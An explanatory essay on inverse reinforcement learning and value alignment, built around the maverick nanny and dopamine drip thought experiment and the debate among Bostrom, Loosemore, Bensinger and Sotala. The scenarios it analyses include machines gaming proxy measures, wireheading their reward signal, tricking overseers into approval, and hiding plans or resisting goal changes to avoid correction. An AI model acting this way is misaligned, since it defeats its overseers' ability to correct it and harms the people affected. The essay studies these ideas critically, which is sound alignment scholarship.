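# Inverse reinforcement learning, value alignment and the maverick nanny with a dopamine drip

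## Goals, rewards and the idea of learning values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Given a record of what a person, an animal or a machine does, an IRL method infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which is higher the better it serves the agent's goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in a three-page abstract (Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*), and researchers have since proposed IRL as a way to give machines human values without anyone having to write them down. The wider aim of making machines pursue what people actually want is called value alignment.

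Much of the interest in learning values arises because specifying goals directly seems to go badly. In the thought experiment of the maverick nanny with a dopamine drip, a powerful machine with the goal of maximising human happiness forces a pleasure drug on everyone. This raises the question of whether a machine that learned its goal from people's behaviour would avoid the nanny's mistake or repeat it.

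### Agents, states, actions and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward function and the machine learns how to act. Sutton and Barto (2018) define the parts in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

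A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem using a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller can meet it by including any relevant history in the state. For example, if last week's quarrel affects whether a friend answers the phone tonight, tonight's state should include the quarrel.

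One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may die, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. One policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Whether another policy would do better depends on the probability that the battery dies, how many more cans the robot finds by searching than by waiting, and how much weight later cans get relative to earlier ones.

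That last item matters because the agent's goal is the total reward over time, and the next reward is only one part of it. Since chance enters at every step, the agent aims at the expected total, which averages over the ways things could go, weighted by their probabilities. For a task with no natural end the total could be infinite, so the usual practice is to shrink each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

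R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected total reward. They allow that the MDP framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to decide, but it applies widely. The actions in an MDP can be voltages in a robot's motors or decisions such as whether to have lunch or whether to go to graduate school.

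A chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If the programmer also rewards it for capturing pieces, the program may find ways to capture pieces even if it loses the game. The program would be working properly, but its reward function would poorly describe what the programmer wanted. This is easy to fix in chess because the rules define winning exactly, but most of what people care about has no such definition.

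### The value-loading problem

The value-loading problem, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it, is how to get a human value into a machine so that the machine pursues it as its final goal. Anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses has too many possible situations for a programmer to list each one with a score, so the programmer has to express the value as a formula.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a programmer who wants a function that scores each possible world by the amount of happiness in it. (Bostrom calls this a "utility function". It works like a reward function, except that it scores whole worlds, while a reward function usually scores single steps.) No programming language has happiness as a built-in term, so the programmer must define it. Bostrom considers a philosopher's definition, "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human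 nature", but the programmer would then have to define "enjoyment", "potentialities" and "human nature", and those definitions would use further words that need defining. Eventually the definition must be written in terms a computer does have, such as arithmetical operations and memory addresses. A programmer would face the same problem with justice or freedom.

People tend to underestimate this, and Bostrom argues that they do so because they don't notice how complex their own values are. He compares this to eyesight. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, yet the brain has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a noisy stream of nerve signals.

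One option is to use something measurable as a proxy for happiness. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotion from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine that maximises the positive emotion this system recognises. A computer can calculate that measure, but as Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem*, the way to get a really high score is to manufacture enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. The recogniser measures only the outward signs of happiness, which a machine can produce without making anyone happy. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

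Timing is also a problem. Early in its development, a machine may lack the concepts to represent happiness. Bostrom argues that if its makers wait until it is far more intelligent than they are, it may already have other goals and resist having them replaced.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis is not convinced by the argument from definitions. In a response quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he likens it to 1960s arguments against machine intelligence, in which people asked how anything so complicated could come from manipulating registers. He also notes that Bostrom uses the difficulty of computer vision to show how hard ethics will be, while assuming that somebody will solve computer vision. Davis's objection seems right, though limited. Programs can now pick out pepper jars in photographs because they learned from examples,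 without anyone having to define a pepper jar. So the happiness argument is a good argument against writing the definition by hand, but a much weaker one against a machine's acquiring the concept in some other way. A machine that has the concept still needs something to make it pursue happiness.

### Learning what to value

Soares similarly points out that writing a formal test for whether a video contains a cat is close to hopeless, but a system can be trained to recognise cats. Value learning applies this to goals, so the machine learns what to pursue from evidence about people instead of having programmers write it down. Daniel Dewey proposed a formal version in *Learning What to Value* in 2011, and Bostrom discusses the approach in his chapter on acquiring values.

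Bostrom illustrates the idea of learning values with an envelope. Someone writes a description of a set of values, seals it in an envelope, and gives a machine the goal of realising those values. The machine does not know what is written, but it can make sensible guesses, such as that the writer is more likely to have asked for less injustice than for lakes covered in plastic bags. Its guesses improve as evidence comes in, while its goal stays the same. The machine has a reason to find out more, because it can serve the values better once it knows them. If it thinks the note is likely enough to concern human welfare, it also has a reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps in the meantime.

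In the formal version, the machine scores each action *a* it could take as follows, and picks the action with the highest score:

Σ_w P(w | evidence, a) × Σ_U P(U is the right one | w) × U(w)

Here *w* ranges over possible worlds and *U* over candidate utility functions. For each pair, the machine multiplies the probability of that world if it takes the action, the probability that the candidate is the right one in that world, and the utility the candidate assigns to that world. It then adds up the results. No real computer could compute the full sum, so any actual system would have to approximate it.

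The middle term is the awkward one. In the envelope example, a utility function is "the right one" if it matches the note. There is no such note for actual people, so someone has to specify what makes a candidate correct and what counts as evidence for it. Doing so involves much of the original difficulty of defining happiness. This is still some progress, since a rule for interpreting evidence about values may be easier to write than the values themselves.

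A value learner is different from a reinforcement learner that gets its rewards from human approval, though the two are easy to confuse. *Superintelligence 21*, from the same reading group, illustrates the difference with a machine whose owner says "friendly" whenever it does something good. A reinforcement learner rewarded by the word would try to hear it as often as possible, even by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about the values it is trying to learn, so it would gain nothing from tricking the owner, which would only make that evidence less informative.

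In the discussion below the notes, a reader objected that this argument is too hasty. Saying "friendly" is what marks an example as positive, so a machine could reasonably generalise from its training that torturing the owner into saying the word is also positive. The reply was that this would not happen if the machine treats the word as a consequence of an action being good. Both points seem correct. The protection comes from the machine's assumption about how the word relates to whether the action is good, and the designers have to get that assumption right.

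The choice of evidence also matters. The most direct evidence would be outcomes with ratings attached, but Soares shows how this could go wrong. If a training set gives real happy people high ratings and real suffering low ones, the simplest pattern that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. The animatronic figures would then rate highly again, because nobody included any with a low rating. The machine could ask about cases its data don't settle, but it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and ask whether brains are necessary only after the programmers have lost interest. Soares therefore considers another option, a machine that builds a model of the person and extracts preferences from it, and gives IRL as an existing technique of roughly this type.

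IRL starts from a policy, or a record of actions, and looks for a reward function that would account for it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it more loosely, as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. An observer who saw the can-collecting robot break off its search and head for the charger whenever its battery ran low could infer that running flat carries a negative reward. Copying the robot's movements would be of little use in a building with a different layout, but the knowledge that cans are worth collecting and running flat is worth avoiding would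 still apply there.

Researchers now apply the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train these models to reproduce demonstrations and to score well on a reward function learned from a judge's choices of the better of two answers. Training on demonstrations alone doesn't produce a reward function that anyone can inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred one from 4,000 demonstrations, using eight features of an answer, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A small model trained only to reproduce the demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. After further training on the inferred reward, the figure was 85.8%. Although the title refers to imitating humans, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations. The inferred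 reward could reflect only differences captured by the eight features, which the researchers had chosen beforehand.

### Ana's evenings

A much smaller case has the same structure. A machine observes what Ana does on ten evenings at home to learn what she values. She calls a friend on eight evenings and watches television on the other two. Each option has two features, the pleasure it gives her and the company it brings, both measured in arbitrary units.

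| Option | Pleasure | Company | Evenings chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a friend | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Watch television | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Permanent pleasure drip | 100 | 0 | Never on offer |

This MDP is very simple, with one state (a free evening) and two actions. Nothing Ana does on one evening changes the next, so discounting doesn't matter. Her policy is to call the friend most of the time. The machine isn't given her reward function. It might model her reward as a weighted sum of pleasure and company, in which case its task is to find the two weights. A person who cared only about pleasure would have a weight of zero on company.

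The third row is the nanny's option, the dopamine drip. It exists in principle, but Ana couldn't have had it on any of the ten evenings, so she has neither accepted nor refused it. A machine powerful enough to act on her behalf might be able to supply it, and would have to decide whether to do so using a reward function inferred entirely from phone calls and television.

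## The nanny, the dopamine drip and what Bostrom wrote

The thought experiment behind the pleasure drip in Ana's table combines separate texts, though people usually credit it to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote about a dopamine drip in a 2012 magazine article. The nanny comes from Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a March 2014 symposium. Bostrom's book came out in July 2014, and in his version the machine uses electrodes.

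The general idea is much older than any of these. *Superintelligence 12*, the reading group's notes on this part of Bostrom's book, gives genies and King Midas as precedents, and the 1947 story *With Folded Hands* as an early application to AI. The texts from 2001 onwards turned the idea into an argument about how to design a machine's goals.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted an alternative to laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots. Laws are ambiguous and someone has to judge how they apply, so Hibbard worried that a machine would behave like a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed giving machines an emotion instead, unconditional love for all humans. His recogniser of happy faces and voices was meant to instil this love by giving a more powerful machine positive reinforcement whenever people were happy.

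Hibbard did foresee a problem with how the machine might add up happiness. If it maximised the average, it might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that raises the average. He therefore wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. The objection that made his proposal famous was about how the machine would detect happiness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised that objection in a text that started a dispute in 2006 and appeared in revised form in 2008. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a powerful enough machine with this network as its measure of success might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky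 cared more about dramatic effect than about truth. He thought the story contradicted itself, because the machine had to be clever enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a person. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human.

Yudkowsky took up that last point in his essay *Magical Categories*. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to the power of that number. Any realistic set of labelled photographs rules out only some of them. If the training set contains human smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles and a rule that doesn't both fit it perfectly. The rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises,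 which the photographs don't determine.

Hibbard has a reasonable case. Trainers could add smiley faces to the training set, labelled as non-smiles, and a better recogniser might generalise more like people do. But the essay also has an argument that doesn't depend on recognition errors. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine learns exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. These would be real smiles by Hibbard's own standard, and a more accurate recogniser would still classify them as smiles.

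By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In 2004 he suggested that human expressions of agreement should shape the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who agree with it. His prediction seems hasty, but he does identify the proposal's weakness, which is that agreement is another outward sign that a powerful machine could manufacture.

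### Jars, a genie and a drip

In later versions the machine acts on the brain, not just the face. Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, first published a list of frequently asked questions about advanced AI in 2011. In the edition that Loosemore quotes, a machine that maximises human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to build a utopia for the brains they have now.

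Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, developed this into a longer thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told, even if that means polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

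Two properties make the genie dangerous. Its "superpower" lets it reach its goals by very efficient methods that nobody expected. Its "literalness" means that it recognises only precise rules and values, without the common sense that people use to fill in the rest. If someone tells it to follow hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only good and should be maximised, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

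Muehlhauser and Helm then replace the genie with a machine and try several goals. When the goal is to maximise human pleasure, they use a neuroscientific account in which certain brain regions add a "gloss" of pleasure to a sensation. The machine could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. It could also restructure their brains so that the gloss attaches to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. If its goal were to minimise suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone.

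They also consider a machine that maximises the satisfaction of people's desires, which would probably also do better by rewiring people to want only to lie on the ground. One reason is that a person's desires often contradict each other, so no possible world would satisfy them all. Another is that people compete, so one person's success can disappoint another, whereas everyone can lie on the ground at once. This case is closer to value learning than the pleasure cases, because a value learner is also supposed to give people what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm credit an early discussion of the subject to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that the more choice of methods people leave to their servants, the more they expose themselves to accidents. Minsky added that people's goals are ambiguous, so stating them more clearly would not be enough.

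Marcus's article, "Moral Machines", appeared on The New Yorker's website in November 2012. He wrote that an all-powerful computer meant to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that popular writing often associates with pleasure. Marcus compared the computer to the sorcerer's apprentice and to a genie that gives people what they ask for rather than what they truly desire. The drip was a passing illustration, and the sentence about it doesn't mention a nanny.

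Loosemore was the first to merge these texts. He combined his nanny with Marcus's drip, then discussed Muehlhauser's jars as a variant of the same scenario, joking that the jars were presumably full of dopamine. He named the scenario to attack it, arguing that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would recognise the drip as a mistake. His reference list includes nothing written by Bostrom. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), published in the magazine *Think* in the same month, gives a short account of the danger. It mentions no drip or electrodes, and its examples of goals not worth devoting a universe to include calculating the decimals of pi and making paperclips.

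### Bostrom's goals and patches

Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". The machine achieves its final goal exactly as written, but in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. His first example is a machine with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making money. As it becomes more capable, the sponsor becomes more satisfied. Eventually the machine works out that it could achieve the goal more fully and reliably by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

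He then goes through a series of goals that a programmer might try.

| Final goal | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| "Make us smile" | Paralyses people's facial muscles into constant smiles |
| "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles" | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| "Make us happy" | Implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains |
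| "Act so as to avoid the pangs of bad conscience" | Removes the part of itself that produces guilt |
| Maximise its own future reward signal, with later reward discounted | Takes over the signal and holds it at maximum |

The machine paralyses faces because this produces more smiling than usual methods such as comedy, which can't keep a whole population smiling all day. The programmer's patch forbids that method but leaves the machine's goal unchanged, so the machine looks for the best method left. It finds one slightly earlier in the same causal chain, in the motor cortex, which sends signals to the face. The programmer could forbid that too, but would need to think of every such method before the machine found it.

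With "make us happy", Bostrom replaces the goal instead of patching it again, and no longer relies on outward signs. He argues elsewhere in the book that happiness is very hard to define for a computer, but here he supposes that the programmers have managed it. The machine's goal is happiness in the sense of a positive state of mind, and the electrodes do produce that state. The goal fails even though the definition is sound, because happiness in this sense is only part of what the programmers wanted, and the machine will give up all the rest to get more of it.

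If the goal is to maximise pleasure, Bostrom thinks copying people's minds into computers is a more plausible first step than using electrodes, which are less efficient. The machine then gives the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, records one minute of the resulting ecstasy, and repeats that minute forever on fast hardware. This digital drug is the closest the passage comes to Marcus's drip. Muehlhauser and Helm's tiny looping minds are similar, but they are new minds, made as small as possible to save resources, while Bostrom's are copies of existing people. As he says, his plan therefore works only if the copies count as "us". A programmer could patch this too, by specifying biological humans, but the machine would then return to the electrodes.

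The last two goals in the table concern the machine's own states. Bostrom calls the reward-signal case wireheading, meaning that the machine gets reward by acting directly on the reward signal instead of on the world. The trainers had hoped to control the machine by rewarding good behaviour, which works only while they control the reward. A machine that has lost interest in everything except its reward could still be dangerous. Bostrom points out that, like an addict, it has to secure its supply, and it could always find some use for more resources in protecting its signal.

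Between these examples, Bostrom answers the objection that a superintelligent machine must know this isn't what anyone meant. He replies that it may well know, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

A few goals that fail cannot show that every goal would, and Bostrom presents them only as illustrations. But he adds that people should not be reassured if they cannot find a perverse solution to a new goal, because a superintelligence might find one they had missed. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) objects that no human strategy could ever win under this approach, because Bostrom answers each one on behalf of a superintelligence that is cleverer by definition. If this were the right way to see the problem, Agar points out, people would have to abandon AI, not just delay it. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised the chapter for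 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was less sure what to make of the argument. He found it hard to say how outlandish a possibility has to be before one can ignore it, given that a superintelligence might make outlandish things likely.

Agar is right that the argument proves too much if we read it as a forecast. It works better as advice about how confident programmers should be in a goal. Programmers who have checked a goal against every case they can think of have still learned very little about the other cases.

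### How the failure works

All of these versions start with a measure that tracks something good in ordinary cases. People usually smile when they are happy, and an evening that gives Ana more pleasure is usually a better evening for her. The measure is a reasonable choice, and tests will tend to support it as long as they resemble ordinary life.

The machine then searches a much larger set of options than the goal's designers considered. Danaher explains this by the filters in human thinking. Someone who wants to make people smile thinks of jokes and presents, and the idea of paralysing faces never comes up. A machine without those filters would consider it along with everything else. Suppose the designers considered a set of options *A* and the machine searches a larger set *B*, which contains all of *A*. The highest score in *B* must be at least as high as the highest score in *A*, because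 everything in *A* is still available. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a better option, and the highest-scoring option in *B* can be far worse than anything in *A*.

The harm comes when the highest-scoring option is one where the score no longer tracks what is good. Ana's options show how easily this can happen. Suppose a programmer scores them by pleasure alone, and that a permanent drip would be bad for her. Calling a friend scores 3 and watching television scores 1, which is the right order, but the drip scores 100. The programmer sees the problem and adds company to the score, with the same weight as pleasure. The call now scores 4, and the other scores don't change. For the call to beat the drip, company would need a weight above 97, since the call's score is 3 plus that weight. On the evenings Ana actually has, any weight from zero upwards puts the call first, so her ordinary life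 gives the programmer no reason to choose a weight anywhere near 97.

If the measure covered everything that matters, in the right proportions, a wider search would only find better options. The argument therefore holds only if the measure leaves something out and some options let the machine score much higher by giving up what was left out. Such options are rare in ordinary life, partly because pleasure is hard to get without the friends, food and work that usually bring it, but a very powerful machine could supply the pleasure without them.

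### What the nanny needs

A machine that could only dial Ana's phone or switch on her television would dial the phone, even if its sole goal were to maximise her pleasure. The flaw in its goal would remain, but without great power the machine would do little harm. Bostrom also says that malfunctions in weak systems have limited effects, and people who survive a failure can try again. His catastrophes require a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop the machine. Forcing a drip on everyone would require such a lead, but a machine in charge of one patient's medication would need much less power to force a drip on that patient.

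Agar thinks this premise is the weak one. In his view, thought experiments like Bostrom's support only a conditional claim, that if a superintelligence formed the goal of driving humanity extinct, people could probably do little about it. They don't show that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. He expects machines to acquire the ability to plan and act in the world gradually, which would give people time to correct them. His example of a machine with plenty of knowledge and little ability to act is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The example has aged badly, but the distinction still holds, because the nanny case shows what a certain kind of machine would do without showing how likely anyone is to build it.

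The case also depends on maximisation. Bostrom considers machines with limited goals, such as making at least a million paperclips, exactly a million, or between 999,000 and 1,001,000. He argues that none of these goals would make a machine stop, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It could always raise the probability slightly by counting again or by building more computers to check its reasoning. But these machines are still maximisers, since each maximises the probability of reaching a limited goal.

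To remove maximisation properly, designers would have to change how the machine chooses, for instance by having it accept the first plan with a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies that this plan need not be sensible, and might even be the one a maximiser would choose. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about maximisers, which have to choose the drip if it scores highest. A machine that accepts any plan above a threshold might settle for good hospitals and shorter working hours, though it might also choose the drip, which clears the threshold easily.

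Some members of the reading group doubted that anyone would build a maximiser. One pointed out that people juggle many goals and settle for good enough, and thought a sensibly designed machine would do the same. Another answered that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. A third proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. This member saw no reason to think the machine would understand the part about paperclips if it couldn't understand the part about not disturbing the world. This seems a good answer to the idea that only the restrictions are hard to specify, but it leaves open how much disturbance to allow, because making even ten paperclips disturbs the world a little.

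Finally, the goal has to stay fixed. If people could change the machine's goal after seeing what the drip did to the first few patients, they could stop it before it ended ordinary human life. Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that their genie never reconsiders. Bostrom instead argues that a machine built to maximise happiness will expect less happiness if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In the sponsor example, it might hide the plan for electrodes until nobody could interfere. This reason weakens if the machine is uncertain about what it should be maximising. The machine with the sealed envelope would treat a patient's protests as evidence about what the envelope says, even though its overall goal of realising the values inside never changes.

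Value learning can therefore remove the fixed measure, but only while the machine keeps treating its estimate of people's values as an estimate. A machine could infer a reward function from Ana's ten evenings, stop learning, and maximise that function. It would then have a fixed goal, as the nanny does, and nobody would have written that goal down or checked it.

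## Would an intelligent machine misread "make us happy"?

Bostrom allows that a superintelligent machine might know that nobody wanted electrodes and implant them anyway because its goal is happiness. Loosemore thinks this is incoherent, because a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would not continue with a plan when everyone was telling it the plan was a mistake. If he is right, value learning is much less necessary, since any machine powerful enough to be dangerous would work out for itself what people meant.

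### Loosemore's argument

The nanny is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop. A machine that clever would know a good deal about the limits of its own reasoning, and Loosemore lists several. Its more abstract concepts have unclear edges, so it might reach a conclusion about "infelicity" without being sure that any particular case is an instance of it. New information can overturn what it believes, and its probabilities contain errors. Engineers may have changed parts of its reasoning system, with unexpected effects. No computer has unlimited resources, so the machine has to cut its searches short, and its conclusions may depend on where it stopped.

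The drip plan comes from reasoning about an abstract concept, happiness, so it is the kind of conclusion that such a machine should distrust. The programmers then object, reminding the machine that its reasoning can go wrong and telling it that it has gone wrong here. According to Loosemore, the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

He calls the assumption behind that reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that follows the doctrine might still give its conclusion a probability of only 80%, but once it has reached that conclusion, it can't treat people's reactions as a sign that its reasoning went wrong. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could follow this doctrine while knowing that its reasoning is fallible. He expects a machine with this design to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

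Loosemore makes a similar point about a safeguard that Yudkowsky had discussed, in which code checks the machine's goals against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky liked the idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore objects that a machine required to ask before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone. He is right if the machine cannot skip that step, but if the programmers' approval is just another quantity to maximise, rewiring them is a good way to get it, and the machine fails in the same way as the nanny, which maximises happiness.

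### Logic and weak constraints

Loosemore thinks people find the nanny plausible because they picture a particular design, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". A machine of this kind stores knowledge as units that each stand for something in the world. It joins these units into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are statements too, and it chooses actions that maximise expected utility. Everything the machine did for Ana would follow from a goal like "maximise Ana's happiness". If the programmers defined happiness badly, nothing else in the system would correct the mistake.

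His alternative is "swarm relaxation". In this design, many small elements, which may mean nothing individually, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints (ones that others can outweigh) as possible. Reading a badly handwritten word is a bit like this, because the letter shapes, the neighbouring words and the topic each favour some readings over others. If a machine's goals worked this way, the drip would fit very well with Ana's liking for pleasure but clash with her refusal, her calls to friends and most of what people have written about happiness, so the machine would probably choose something else.

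When Loosemore wrote, nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people were examples of the swarm relaxation kind. Language models have since strengthened his case. They are neural networks, which he considered closer to swarm relaxation than to logical AI, and their code contains no explicit goal.

The seven billion people are less reassuring, though, because many of them have sold addictive drugs to customers who begged for help quitting, and the contradiction didn't stop their minds from working. Spreading a goal over many constraints makes one badly chosen definition less likely to cause disaster, but it doesn't determine which constraints the system has or how much weight each one gets. If pleasure had enough weight, the system would still choose the dopamine drip. And although a trained network contains no single statement of its goal,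 developers often train it on a single score, which can be wrong.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2013. His reply was that the genie knows, but doesn't care.

Bensinger imagines someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The person argues that this cannot have happened, because a superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody had made it hate people. The argument leaves out the possibility that the machine understood the wish but was pursuing something else. A machine can have accurate beliefs about what people value without those beliefs affecting its goals.

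He thinks this could happen because people would write the goals of an early version, a "seed", before either they or the seed understood human values well. The seed would then improve itself, but by the time it understood those values, it would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had. The programmers could tell the seed to adopt better values once it understood them, but they would have to give it criteria for recognising better values, and they could get the criteria wrong. Bensinger grants that code that made a machine care about its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem, but somebody has to write that code before the machine is clever enough to help.

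Loosemore replied in the comments that Bensinger had misread him. He was objecting to how uneven the imaginary machine's intelligence is, not claiming that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" must be too dumb to do harm. The machine has the goal of making humans happy, yet it sees nothing wrong with a plan that every human says would not make them happy. It also passes every other test of subtlety, including defeating people who try to unplug it. Loosemore thought that anyone who believed in such a machine had to show that it was possible.

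The answer depends on how the machine's goal represents "make humans happy". Suppose Ana's machine has the goal of doing whatever its programmers meant by making her happy. If she refuses the drip and the programmers support her, the machine has strong evidence that they meant something else. If it gives her the drip anyway, it acts against its own goal, so Loosemore's contradiction is real in this case.

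Now suppose that its goal is the pleasure score, on which a call to a friend gets 3 and the drip gets 100. The machine can be certain that Ana doesn't want the drip, that the programmers are horrified and that they chose a poor measure, and the drip still scores 100. Some of the errors on Loosemore's list would change its choice. If someone showed that the drip gave only 2 units of pleasure, the machine would go back to dialling the phone, but nobody objects to the drip on those grounds.

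In Loosemore's imagined conversation, the programmers tell the nanny that its reasoning can fail, and that a design error that makes it act against their intentions is "a perfect example" of such a failure. The argument goes wrong here, because if the programmers gave the machine the wrong goal, the mistake was theirs, and the machine's reasoning may be fine. Researchers at MIRI compare this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. Those people don't suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent, and that isn't illogical.

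Loosemore's argument is stronger when the goal is given as a sentence. A machine told to "make us happy" has to interpret the instruction, and people's protests are evidence about whether it has done so correctly. People now instruct language models this way, and a literal dopamine drip would be an unlikely response. But the instruction affects what the machine does only because training has inclined it to do what people mean.

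A value learner is meant to have that inclination, but it will only have it if its designers have set it up to count protests as evidence.

### Sotala's two theses

Sotala (2015) had previously argued for MIRI's more pessimistic position, but in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* he accepted part of Loosemore's view after a long discussion in an online group. He imagines programmers testing a machine with harder and harder requests. They ask it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, and then say whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. Each request requires the machine to know more about what the programmers have in mind. A machine that ignored context badly enough to choose the drip would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block.

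Sotala concludes that Muehlhauser and Helm, who wrote about the Golem Genie, conflated two claims. The first, which he calls the Indifference Thesis, is that a machine can be dangerous without being hostile if it doesn't care about some of the things people care about. People, for example, destroy animals' habitats to build houses without hating the animals. The second, the Difficulty Thesis, is that getting machines to care about human values in the right way is so difficult that even a careful and sophisticated attempt may fail. The genie illustrates the Indifference Thesis well but doesn't support the Difficulty Thesis, because nobody can wire an English sentence directly into a machine as its goal, and such a literal-minded machine would have failed its tests.

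The test argument has a gap, however, because a machine that understood its programmers perfectly but wanted only to maximise pleasure would also move the blocks and write the sonnet if passing the tests would give it the power to act. Sotala partly anticipates this, and still defends a Weak Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder for a machine to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

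He used to hold the stronger view that failure was very likely, because human values are too complex to sum up in a few rules and losing even one of them could be catastrophic. By 2015 he still thought that values were complex, but he saw this as less of an obstacle. Researchers had found that an algorithm trained on a fairly simple task, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, picks up many regularities of the world as a side effect.

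The remaining question is whether a machine that learned from the same evidence as people would arrive at the same values. Sotala calls the view that it could arrive at different ones the Degrees of Freedom Thesis. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had recently proposed the Value Learning Thesis, roughly the opposite view, that people can expect a machine to acquire human values if they teach it those values.

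Sotala suggests several ways Goertzel could be wrong. One is that people may have a source of information that the machine lacks, such as an inborn capacity for empathy. Sotala once spoke to someone who reported having no emotional empathy and had believed until quite late in life that crying was a deliberate tactic for getting sympathy. This person learned otherwise only when a partner was crying in their arms. Until then they had been socially successful, even charismatic, while treating social interaction as a complicated game.

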